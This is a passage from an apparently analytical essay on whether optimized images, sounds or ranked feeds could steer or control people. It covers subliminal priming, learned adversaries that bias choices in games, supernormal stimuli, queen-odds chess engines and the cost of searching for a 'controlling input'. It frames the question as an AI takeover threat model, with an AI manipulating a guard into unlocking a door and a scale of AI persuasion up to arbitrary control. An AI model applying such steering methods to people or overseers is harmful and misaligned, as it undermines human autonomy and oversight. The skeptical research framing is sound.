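Attempts to steer people towards a brand by showing them its name too briefly to notice have had mixed results. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment in which 173 students made a hypothetical choice between 7-Up and Nestea. Some had seen a brand name for 17 milliseconds, and warning them beforehand helped to protect them from its influence. Huestegge, in *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, found hints of an effect in a first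 experiment with 230 people. A second experiment, with 146 people, was meant to make them as thirsty as possible, which should have made the message most likely to work, but it found no effect. This work appeared as a short conference abstract, so it is hard to judge in detail, but it weakens the case that hidden brand names influence choices.

### Are strong effects always crude?

Among the cases that affect the body or behaviour, the strong involuntary effects are crude, and the specific effects are weak or need the person's cooperation. Flashing light can affect someone strongly, but it can't make them carry out a chosen act. A hypnotist can ask for almost any act, but only from someone who has agreed to listen. This may be because reflexes produce only a few fixed movements, whereas unlocking a door takes a plan and a series of movements, which a person has to organize around their own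 goals.

Perception doesn't fit this pattern so well. The Müller-Lyer illusion is both specific and hard to resist. Gaziv and colleagues' heavily altered photographs also usually got people to name the animal the researchers had chosen. So a stimulus can strongly and specifically affect what someone perceives, but none of these cases shows such an effect on what an unwilling person does.

An attacker might still find such effects useful. If the goal is to get a guard out of the way, a seizure might be enough, whatever the guard does during it. An illusion that made a guard mishear an order could also lead him to do something specific, but it would work by deceiving him, as a misread badge would.

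People mostly discovered these effects by accident or designed the stimuli by hand, so the pattern may partly reflect how little anyone has searched for exceptions. In one small search, Guan and Valiant looked for more clips like "Laurel", a recording that became famous in 2018 because about half of listeners heard "Yanny". They compared 5,000 words, listened to the 50 most promising, and tested the best five on 15 people. All five divided the listeners. For example, a slowed and filtered recording of "worlds" sounded like "worlds" to five people, "yikes" or "yites" to four, and "nights" or "lights" to six. More examples of this seemingly rare illusion were fairly easy to find, although they still changed only what people heard.

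## Steering choices by selecting what a person meets next

An attacker who controls what a person meets next may be able to steer their choices without a strange image or sound. For example, a card sharp who lets a newcomer win the first few hands uses ordinary cards but influences the newcomer through the order of wins and losses. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to discover such tactics by itself.

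### Building the adversary

Their method has three steps:

1. Volunteers play a simple game with no adversary, and the researchers train a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice.
2. The researchers freeze that network and let a second program, the adversary, play against it many thousands of times. The adversary learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with a score for the outcomes its designers want.
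3. The trained adversary plays against new people.

A recurrent network keeps a short list of numbers, its internal state, that summarises the game so far. It updates this state every turn:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here x is the internal state, a is the person's choice, r is the reward it brought, and o is what the screen shows. The network turns xₜ into a probability πₜ for each possible next choice. Training adjusts its weights Θ to minimise

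L(Θ) = −Σ log πₜ(aₜ)

where the sum runs over every turn of every volunteer. If the network gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.8, that turn adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gave that choice only 0.1, the turn adds 2.3. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had already used such networks to model the choices of people with and without depression. The networks in the 2020 experiments were tiny, and Dezfouli and colleagues needed only three to ten units for each.

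This network is a surrogate model, like those that attackers use against image classifiers. The adversary for the first game trained for up to 900,000 steps, far more than any volunteer would sit through. Once a real person is playing, the network tracks their choices instead of making its own. It updates its internal state after each turn, and the adversary uses that state to pick the next reward or event, which makes the procedure a closed loop.

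### Three games

An unrestricted adversary could reward one option and never the other, so Dezfouli and colleagues limited what it could do in each game. They recruited the new players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

| Game | What the adversary chose | Limit | People used to fit the model | New people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | Which square would pay on each turn | Exactly 25 rewards for each square | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square, against a baseline of 50% |
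| Go/no-go | The order of the signals | 90% "go" signals, 10% "no-go" | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust game | How much money to return | One of five shares, from nothing to everything | 232 | 209 with a profit-seeking adversary, 155 with a fair one | The first earned more than random repayment did, and the second left a smaller gap between the players |

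In the first game, people chose between a square on the left and one on the right 100 times, and saw a smiley face whenever their choice was rewarded. The adversary had to place the rewards before each choice. In simulations against the model, the adversary first rewarded the target square repeatedly. Once the player had settled on that square, it put rewards on the other one, where the player was unlikely to find them. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try elsewhere, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

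A smiley face is an ordinary picture with no special power. The players responded sensibly to the rewards they had seen, but the adversary manipulated their judgement by arranging for them to see a misleading sample.

The adversary depended on a good model of its target. It won 76.4% of choices against the model fitted to people and 70% against real people. Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary to exploit Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. That adversary won 73.4% of choices against the algorithm, but 58.1% against the model of people. The adversary built for people won 55.2% against a model of the algorithm. As with images, an attack developed on a poor model of its target loses most of its effect. An adversary can also push the game into situations that never arose in the original data, where the model's predictions are least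 reliable.

In the go/no-go game, players had to press a key for common signals and do nothing for rare ones. The adversary could only rearrange the signals over 350 turns, and it received no information about how the player was doing. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but spread them out enough that players could not brace for a cluster. This added about two errors per person, raising the error rate from 2.7% to 3.3% of turns. Dezfouli and colleagues excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so the result may not apply to the least attentive players.

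In each of the trust game's ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. If the person invested 10 units, the adversary received 30, and returning 10 would leave both with 20. The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first to gain the person's trust, then cut its repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. It earned more than a player that repaid at random, but this is weak evidence of steering, because any player that keeps more of each investment may earn more. The pattern of repayments is better evidence that the adversary had learned to exploit trust.

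### Does steering need a learned model?

A much simpler method has worked equally well in the two-squares game. Dezfouli and colleagues borrowed the game and its data from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). The contest invited researchers to bias people's choices under the same limit of 25 rewards per option. The entry that produced the largest bias, described by Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025), was a hand-written rule based on the idea that people like regularity. The target gave rewards at regular intervals that slowly lengthened, and the pattern broke down whenever the player tried the other option. The 262 people who played under this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time.

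The contest organisers viewed mathematical models more favourably. Their paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, compared such models with psychological principles, and Technion UK (2025) reports that the models can be more effective. Still, the hand-written rule shows that an attacker can produce a large bias in this game without a neural network.

A learned model had a clearer advantage in *Learning to Lie* (2025), which tested 25 human teams with an AI assistant. The assistant worked against each team for fifteen rounds, after ten rounds without attacks. When it used a model learned from data, the 13 teams it attacked scored significantly below the level projected from their first ten rounds (p < 0.01). When it used a hand-built model of human thinking, the drop for the other 12 teams could have been chance (p = 0.12). Team decisions may give a learned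 model more to exploit than a choice between two squares does, but 25 teams are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Exaggerated natural signals

Animals can also respond more strongly to a crude exaggeration, which biologists call a supernormal stimulus, than to the real thing. The best-known examples come from the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked even more at a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip. Male sticklebacks, small fish that defend territories, attacked wooden models with red undersides, and a redder model could provoke a fiercer attack than a real rival. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes adult birds preferring to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg" of the wrong colour.

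Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a related species. Chicks pecked it an average of 20.9 times in 30 seconds, compared with 10.4 for a model of an adult's head. She then gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time. The white rings added 6.7 pecks, the red colour 3.5, extra length 0.6 and thinness 0.1. These total 10.9, close to the difference of 10.5 between the rod and the unmodified head. The effects of the features added up much as they would in the weighted sum of a simple classifier.

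The effect almost disappeared in another of her tests, where most of the models had at least three of the rod's features. The chicks pecked the rod 22.0 times and the ordinary model head 20.1 times. Ross-Smith suggests that so many attractive models had made the chicks peck more overall. The advantage of an exaggerated signal may therefore depend on what else the animal has just seen.

It is also unclear why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill seen from below, but Ross-Smith's chicks pecked a model of that view no more than an ordinary profile. The rod may look like food to the chicks, such as a worm, or their preference for it may be a by-product of how their nervous system works. The biologist Carel ten Cate found that Tinbergen had never done the definitive experiment on the colour of the bill's red spot and had extrapolated from several others (Acronym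 Required, 2009). Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues repeated and extended the colour tests in *Tinbergen revisited* (2009).

Exaggerated signals can also fail. The begging calls of cuckoo chicks are a standard example of a supernormal stimulus, because they get other birds to feed a chick that is not theirs. But in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, recordings of these calls did not make barn swallows bring more food, and the males brought less.

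When these signals work, they trigger something the animal already does. A gull chick pecks, a stickleback attacks and a nesting bird sits. The experimenter can make the response stronger or aim it at the wrong object, but does not choose the response.

### Ranked and generated feeds

A social media feed shares features with both kinds of experiment. The ranking system predicts how likely a viewer is to watch or react to each available post, shows the most promising ones, and learns from what the viewer does. This closed loop can make steady progress because viewing time varies by degrees, whereas a door is either locked or unlocked.

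Ranking can only choose among existing posts, but a program that generates video could exaggerate what attracts viewers to them, as the striped rod exaggerates the features of a real bill. Ross-Smith describes peak shift, in which an animal that has learned to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one responds most to a new stimulus that exaggerates the difference between them. If people's tastes in video work the same way, a generator could find an exaggerated version of what one viewer likes without anyone understanding its appeal. This hypothesis is reasonable, but we can't infer from experiments on gulls how strong the effect would be in people, who can think about what they are watching.

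Randomized experiments show that ranking affects how long people stay on social media. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party had not changed detectably.

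Effects on mood and opinion have been small. In an experiment published in 2014, Adam Kramer and colleagues hid some emotional posts from the feeds of about 689,000 Facebook users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, though word counts are a poor measure of how someone feels. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported a ten-day experiment on X that moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down the feed. This shifted people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

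The last result is the most relevant to an attacker, because the researchers picked posts for their likely effect on a particular attitude. Meta's ordinary ranking was not designed to produce any one political opinion, so the lack of a detectable change in 2020 does not show that a feed built to do so would fail. But all three experiments rearranged or hid existing posts, so they did not test media generated for one person's brain, which is what Sohl-Dickstein fears.

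### From a biased choice to a specified act

The results with the two squares are examples of biased choice, the third grade of effect. The experimenters supplied both options, and players had no prior reason to prefer either. Dezfouli and colleagues paid 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each smiley face. In the contest, the people whom the hand-written rule had biased least found 28 smiley faces on average, while the rest found 24.6, a difference of about three cents. Players therefore stood to lose little money by following the pattern.

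The adversary also controlled all the evidence about which square was better. Outside the laboratory, people can ask someone else, remember earlier experiences or stop playing. This might matter a lot, since attempts to influence everyday decisions have had much smaller effects. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes to how options are presented, such as a different default. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for their own rule. Most nudges do not adapt to each person's last choice, so the comparison is loose, but a large effect on low-stakes choices between two squares is a poor guide to decisions people care about.

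Even in the game, the adversary could not rely on any particular choice, because on average three in ten went the other way.

An attacker who controlled a guard's surroundings could still use these methods. Weeks of false alarms might teach the guard to ignore the alarm, and an intruder could arrive late in a quiet shift, when a lapse is more likely. Failing to stop the intruder would then be a mistake, like misreading a badge, rather than obedience. To get the same guard to unlock the door knowingly, the attacker would have to overcome the guard's wish to keep intruders out, and the players in the games had no comparable aim.

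## Whether an input that produces obedience could exist

No method tested so far can make a guard knowingly open a door he wants to keep shut. But researchers have tried only a tiny share of all possible images and sounds, so their failures don't rule out an input that would work. People who take this possibility seriously often argue from general facts about brains instead.

### The argument and its gap

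The case for a controlling input has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and its state determines how a person acts.
2. For every act that a person's body can perform, some brain state leads to that act.
3. Sights and sounds change the state of the brain.
4. Evolution never tested the brain against inputs that a computer had optimized, so it had no chance to remove any weakness to them.

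The conclusion is that some sight or sound would make a person perform any act the attacker chose.

The first three premises are hard to deny. Researchers have started and stopped seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, so the right change in a brain can override whatever else an animal is doing. But they had to add proteins that made the neurons sensitive to light, then shine light directly on the exposed brain. Photosensitive epilepsy shows that light entering through the eyes can also override the will, though only by disrupting the brain's normal activity.

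The conclusion doesn't follow, because the required brain state may be one that no sight or sound can produce. A lift can physically stop halfway between two floors, and pressing its buttons moves it, but no sequence of presses will make it stop there. In symbols, the brain changes from moment to moment as

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, uₜ)

where s is the state of the brain, u is what the person sees and hears, and F stands for the workings of the brain. Let R(s₀) be all the states that sights and sounds can produce from the present state s₀, and let A be all the states that lead to the chosen act. A controlling input exists only if

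R(s₀) ∩ A ≠ ∅

which means that at least one state belongs to both sets. The second premise guarantees that A contains something, and the third that R(s₀) contains more than one state, but they do not guarantee any overlap.

The two sets overlap for many acts. For example, the guard unlocks the door every morning when he sees his manager outside. He has a good reason to unlock it, so this isn't control. An attacker needs a route to the same act that gives him no reason, and the premises don't involve reasons, so they don't show that such a route exists.

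The attacker also can't know the exact state of the guard's brain, which depends on how he slept and what he was just thinking about. To be useful in practice, an input would have to work from most of the states he is likely to be in. A single image that controlled everybody would have to meet a stricter requirement and work from most states of most brains. The four premises don't establish that an input could work from even one exact state.

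### Weaknesses that nobody has tested for

The fourth premise is only partly true. Animals have evolved alongside others that exploit their senses, as cuckoo chicks exploit their foster parents' hearing with begging calls. People have always lived among others who would gain from controlling them, so if a tone of voice could compel a stranger to obey, somebody would probably have noticed. But until recently no one could adjust thousands of points of light separately, so the premise is much more plausible for computer-generated images and videos.

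The board game Go shows that a system can perform extremely well and still have a serious weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an adversary, a program trained to beat a particular Go program, that seems to exploit a flaw common to several Go programs. It also won some games against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which can play better than any person, even though it had not practiced against either. It won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, which was searching deeply enough to consistently beat several of the world's top 30 players.

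The human brain may well have undiscovered weaknesses too. But the win rate was only 3.5%, so the attack may lose most of its power against a new target. The adversary also only had to make its opponent lose, which many different mistakes could do. An undiscovered weakness in people might let an image cause nausea, a false memory or a strange colour without making anyone open the door.

### How much control is in question?

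People who agree that an AI might be very persuasive can still disagree about whether it could control anyone. A scale from online debate about AI risk separates these possibilities for an AI that can reach people only through text or sound.

| Level | What the AI can do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Influence people less than a friend or a fairly good salesperson can | People know it is a machine and can close the laptop |
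| 2. Ordinary human | Influence them about as well as the best salesperson at a local car dealer | Much human influence depends on offering money, status or company |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give people goals they would never otherwise have had | Famous leaders may have owed their power mostly to circumstances |
| 4a. Leader at scale | Do the same to a great many people, with a different approach for each | Tailoring to individuals may add little once there are about 100 types of message |
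| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Make people do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnosis seems to need a suggestible and willing person |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Produce any movement the body can make, such as moving an arm one inch at the sound of a noise | The brain may be too chaotic, too costly to simulate or too hard to reach |

The person who proposed the scale would be surprised by anything above level 4a, and very surprised by level 5. Levels 1 to 4a are mostly persuasion and manipulation through words. Control through the senses belongs to the last two levels, but it doesn't require everything in level 5. Good arguments against complete control may therefore not rule out a narrower kind, which could still be terrible if it let an attacker make people perform just one dangerous act, even if no sound could move their limbs directly.

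### Three doubts about full control

One reason for doubt is that the brain may be chaotic. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny difference at the start grows until it changes the outcome, which is why nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in a forecast of someone's brain doubled every second. Measuring the brain a thousand times more precisely would then extend the accurate part of the forecast by only about ten seconds, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

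AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that predictions of human brains have limits that even unlimited cognitive ability would not remove. Extra intelligence helps little in tic-tac-toe, which people can already play almost perfectly, and it may help just as little in a task that is too hard for anyone.

A reader's reply to the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that people can steer things they can't predict. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where the flippers can still control it, and avoids the more chaotic parts. An AI in conversation with someone could similarly adjust what it says after every answer. A ten-second clip gives it much less opportunity to adjust, unless it can watch the guard and alter the clip while it is playing.

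Chaos is also a poor argument against the existence of such an input. If small changes in what a person sees can have large effects on the brain, more brain states may be within reach. But chaos would prevent the attacker from working out which input would lead to which state.

Even someone who knew the exact state of a brain might find that simulating its next few seconds took more computing than anyone could provide. This too is an argument about finding the input, not about whether one exists, and an attacker may not need a full simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues needed only tiny networks to exploit people's choices in simple games. Ginis, in *VUB professor Vincent Ginis in De Standaard*, describes scams, clickbait and large-scale testing of web pages as brute-force attacks on the mind, which people discovered by trial and error without understanding how anyone thinks. His examples support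 the view that an attacker could do without a simulation. But scammers mostly deceive people, and they can make money even if nearly everyone ignores them, so their success is weak evidence that an input could compel one particular guard.

The remaining doubt is that an attacker can learn only a limited amount about a person's brain from their behaviour, and can change only a limited amount of it through their eyes and ears. Two computers can display the same picture while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack on one will generally fail on the other. Similarly, two guards who behave alike on every ordinary shift might differ in the brain connections an attack depends on. If too little gets through the senses to produce the brain state needed for obedience, no controlling input exists.

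The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "Words don't work that way." His experience of ordinary sentences doesn't settle this. Even with so short an input, a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ sequences, and he has met almost none of them. Ordinary inputs are also weak evidence about optimized ones, since image classifiers that label ordinary images correctly can mislabel images optimized to fool them.

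Caplan is still probably right about ten words. Attacks on classifiers combine a great many faint changes. A minute of video, with 24 frames a second of 224 by 224 pixels each, has about 217 million values to adjust, but a ten-word message has only ten words. Each word would need a much larger effect, and words affect people mainly through their meaning. Ten words can give somebody news that changes what they want to do, but that would be giving them a reason. Caplan's objection is weaker against a long video, which he was not discussing.

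### Chess without a queen

Sceptics sometimes use chess to illustrate the narrow channel. They say even a brilliant program will lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use chess to make nearly the opposite point. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that we can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without knowing its moves in advance, and equally sure that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. This argument concerns who would win, not whether any particular method would work. The methods named in the summary include hacking, as well as payment and blackmail, which give people reasons to comply.

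People can test chess with missing pieces by playing LeelaQueenOdds, a version of the free program Leela Chess Zero that starts without its queen. It was one of two programs added to the chess website Lichess to challenge lower-rated players, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on his home computers, reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that it had played 698,000 games there by 6 December 2025.

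A mediocre player usually loses to LeelaQueenOdds in a fast game. When players had three minutes each plus two seconds per move, they needed a Lichess rating of about 2767 to break even against it when it played White, according to Kaufman (2025) in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. Few people without a chess title play that well. When it played Black, which it had not trained for, the figure was 2607.

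A related program plays without its queen against an opponent missing one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to beat the program over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes per player, the program scored more than 86% over the first 300 games. The organisers then added a second per move, and grandmaster Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. The next best challenger scored 25 to 32.

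#### Where the strength comes from

The volunteers who build these programs start with a strong Leela network and have it play hundreds of thousands of games, a piece or more down, against networks that imitate people. During a real game, LeelaQueenOdds models its opponent as able to examine only about 40 positions before replying. It plays many moves that a perfect opponent would refute but that it predicts a person will answer badly. According to a post in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it chooses the trickiest move instead of the strongest and avoids exchanging pieces because a crowded board gives people more chances to make mistakes.

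*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that when the program played without a queen, searching more than about 800 positions with the standard method did not improve its play. With more search, it played more like an ordinary strong engine, which chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well and so does worse with a large handicap. A new method that continued to model a weaker opponent gained about 150 rating points against people, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 70%. Like Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, the program succeeded largely because it had a better model of its opponents.

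#### Half the pieces

By the usual count, a chess player's starting pieces are worth 39 points and the queen is worth 9, so playing without a queen gives up less than a quarter of the total. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* covers larger handicaps, including games in which the program starts without its bishops and knights, which are worth 12 points and make up half its pieces other than pawns. One person who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess beat the program at that handicap after about nine attempts, one of which ended in stalemate. The same person had given up against LeelaQueenOdds after several defeats.

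With so few pieces left, the program had few possible moves, and the player could check that each one was harmless. The largest handicap offered, a queen and both rooks, removes 19 points, almost half the army's value. The sceptics' example may therefore be about right if "half" is taken literally, but most people still lose when the program has a very large handicap that is smaller than that.

Players also do better when they have more time to think. Rough estimates from April 2025 put the international rating needed to break even with LeelaQueenOdds at about 2850, the level of the world's best players, in one-minute games. The estimate fell to 2350 with five minutes each and about 2200 with ten. Kaufman, at 78, said he generally lost fast games at queen odds and won slower ones.

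Losing to the program can feel like an attack on the mind. In a comment included in Gwern Branwen's *‘adversarial examples (human)’ directory*, a player named Järviniemi says he needed more than 50 very fast games to win one. He felt that the program was exploiting his weaknesses, and he found it hard to stop because every loss seemed to come from one silly mistake.

These results are a good reason not to assume that a handicap protects people from a much more capable opponent. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could control a person. A chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a guard can look away from a screen. The program can win if its opponent makes any of many mistakes, but it cannot make them play one particular move. The player also chooses each losing move because it looks good. An AI might outwit a guard in this way, but he would still be acting on his own judgement.

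### Would one pattern work on everyone?

A fictional image like Langford's Parrot affects everyone who sees it but means nothing to them. Evidence from AI systems suggests that an input is unlikely to have both properties. In an online debate about a science-fiction story, one participant observed that inputs that fool many AI systems tend to look more reasonable to people. Another replied that this counts against the existence of meaningless patterns that control human minds. If the same input works on very different systems, it probably works because of something they have all learned about the world, rather than accidental connections within each one.

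The experiments with optimized images mostly support that reply, because the pictures that most reliably made people name a chosen animal contained visible features of that animal. However, universal perturbations often transfer between networks even though they look like meaningless texture. Those networks are much more like each other than like a brain, though. Very faint changes to a picture also influenced people without adding anything obvious to it, but only slightly. The argument therefore makes it unlikely that a meaningless pattern could powerfully affect everybody, but doesn't rule it out.

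An attacker could tailor the pattern to one person's brain rather than look for one that works on everyone. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests a mild version of this for chess, in which the program would study one player's past games instead of relying on a model of average human play. A comment on *Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors* proposes that changing only a few features of a stimulus can fool people, but that most such stimuli would not work on all brains. It notes that even familiar illusions fail on some viewers. On this view, a pattern could control one person and look like static to another.

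This reply avoids the argument about shared features, but it rules out transfer, which made adversarial examples seem relevant to people. A pattern that depended on the quirks of one guard's brain would not transfer from a network or another person. The attacker would need detailed knowledge of that particular brain, and the brain would have to stay similar enough between the measurement and the attack for the pattern to still work.

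Lasting obedience would be harder still. The effects of hypnosis wear off as the brain returns to its usual state, so a pattern would have to have an effect that sustained itself for weeks while the guard slept, learned and talked to other people. Participants in the same debate suggested cults as a human example of lasting control. But a cult responds to what its members do, rewards obedience and controls much of what they see and hear over a long time. It also relies on instructions and promises that its members understand.

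## Whether a controlling input could be found and delivered

Even if some image would make a guard unlock a door, an attacker would have to find it among all the images that would not, and then get it to the guard's eyes intact. People who attack an image classifier usually have its gradients or a good surrogate model, can test many candidates on a network that never changes, and can feed it the exact file they made. An attacker who targets a person has, at best, a weaker version of each advantage.

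### How many trials a search takes

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's choice, so the simplest method is to show people an image and see what they do. Suppose they choose between two options, and the attacker wants to know whether the image raises the share choosing the target from 50% to 52%. Researchers often plan such a test to have 80% power at the 5% level. That gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the image does nothing. The number of trials they need is about

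n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

where p is the share they hope to detect, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For p = 0.52 this gives about 4,900 trials, which take 2.7 hours at two seconds each. Testing 1,000 images separately on one person would take about 2,700 hours, or eleven months of eight-hour days without a day off.

Larger effects are much cheaper to detect, because an effect five times as large needs only about a twenty-fifth as many trials.

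| Share choosing the target | Trials for one image | Time for one image | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 2.7 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 55% | 780 | 26 minutes | 435 hours |
| 60% | 194 | 6.5 minutes | 108 hours |
| 70% | 47 | 1.6 minutes | 26 hours |

If the attacker tests 1,000 images and none of them works, about 50 will still seem to have an effect, half of them in the wrong direction. To keep the chance of even one such false alarm at 5%, the attacker would need about 15,000 trials per image to detect the 52% effect.

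An image that controlled people completely would be easy to recognise, since one showing might be enough, but its rarity would make it hard to find. If one image in a million worked, an attacker who showed a new one every two seconds would get through a million in 23 days. If one in a trillion worked, a trillion images would take more than 60,000 years at the same rate. Nobody knows the true proportion. It could be far smaller than either of these, since the number of possible pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 362,000 digits.

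The trials also have to measure the action the attacker wants. Volunteers can press buttons for an afternoon, but the attacker can't ask the guard to unlock the door 4,900 times. If an image worked on the guard 1% of the time and the attacker could try it once per shift, it would take 298 shifts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Each failure would also give the guard a chance to report a strange picture.

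### Faster searches

An adaptive search spends fewer trials on images that look useless. Suppose one of the 1,000 images moves the choice to 60% and the others do nothing. The attacker could show each image 100 times, keep the best-scoring tenth and test only those fully. This would take about 66 hours instead of 108, but the first round would discard the effective image about one time in four. If that image moved the choice only to 52%, the first round would discard it more than four times in five.

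Altering the images that do well and testing the new versions can be more efficient, because each round builds on the last. Ponce and colleagues used this method to evolve images to excite neurons in monkeys, in about 10,000 showings. But they scored each image by counting spikes, which gives a finer measure than a choice between two buttons.

An attacker can estimate something like a person's gradient from their choices alone. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) showed ten people two brief displays in each trial and asked which contained a faint patch of stripes. In one version, he added random noise to every pixel of both displays. He then averaged the noise in the displays people chose and subtracted the average noise in the displays they rejected. This gave a map of which pixels swayed people's choices, and in which direction.

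Every trial gives some information about every pixel, so this is much faster than testing pixels one by one. Neri collected about 3,300 trials per person with this type of noise, for a patch of 65 by 65 pixels. At two seconds per trial, that would take 1.8 hours. The number of trials needed for an equally accurate map grows roughly in proportion to the number of values in the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, has 36 times as many values as the patch, so it would need about 118,000 trials, or 65 hours.

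The map applies only to the question the person answered, so a map of how someone detects faint stripes would not help an attacker make that person unlock a door. Even for stripes, the map was incomplete. When Neri compared several types of noise, no single weighted sum explained all the results, and he had to add a mechanism that adjusts its own sensitivity.

Pooling answers from many people takes just as many trials but far less time. A platform with five million users could collect the 4.9 million answers for all 1,000 images by asking nearly every user one question. But pooling finds images that sway the average viewer. An image that pushed half the viewers towards the target and the other half away from it would appear to have no effect.

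### How much behaviour reveals

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An advanced typist types about ten letters a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded (11.8) and playing the video game StarCraft (10), but their figure for reading is higher, at 28 to 45.

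One estimate puts the information arriving at the senses at about a billion bits a second, a hundred million times as much as a person's deliberate actions convey. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a much lower estimate for what the eye sends to the brain, about 10 million bits a second, and treats such figures as accurate only to within a factor of about ten. By either estimate, an attacker can send a person far more information than the person sends back through deliberate actions.

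A person's behavior conveys only about 10 bits of information a second, which would make it hard to learn the details of one brain. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person's genes and a century of learning could together supply at most about 5 gigabytes of information. Reading out that much at 10 bits a second would take more than 120 years. An attacker would not need all of it, and could learn much of what people have in common by studying others. The low rate also would not in itself protect anyone from control, because picking one act from 1,000 equally likely ones takes only about 10 bits. A person can therefore express a disastrous decision in about a second.

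Cameras might also pick up information that the estimate leaves out. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist hits the keys, and treat yawns and blinks as adding almost nothing, because these don't change the typed text. But a blink or a brief hesitation might give an attacker useful evidence that an image had some effect. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the 10-bit limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks convincing.

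Eye tracking would also record where a person looks and how wide their pupils are, which varies with arousal as well as light. These measures change by degrees, so they could help guide the search for a controlling input when the only other feedback is that the guard's door stays locked. But they would help only if the changes indicated progress toward obedience. An image that widens the guard's pupils might be bringing him closer to obeying, or it might just be startling him.

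Recording from the brain has not let people express their intentions any faster. Zheng and Meister report that an implant with about 100 electrodes let a paralysed person write 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second, by imagining handwriting. A speech implant reached 62 words a minute, about half the typist's rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) questions whether adding electrodes would help much, because people may form intentions more slowly than the equipment can read them.

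An attacker would care more about how the brain reacts to pictures than about intentions, and a scanner can measure thousands of those reactions at once. In *StimFlow*, Bui, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly an encoding model, which predicts brain responses to pictures, can adapt to a new person. They trained it on three people and then adjusted it with one to four hours of scans from a fourth. With one hour, or about 750 picture showings, its predictions were 54% as accurate as those of a model trained on about 40 hours from each of the four people. With four hours, they were 61% as accurate. Averaging five predictions for each picture raised these figures to 60% and 69%.

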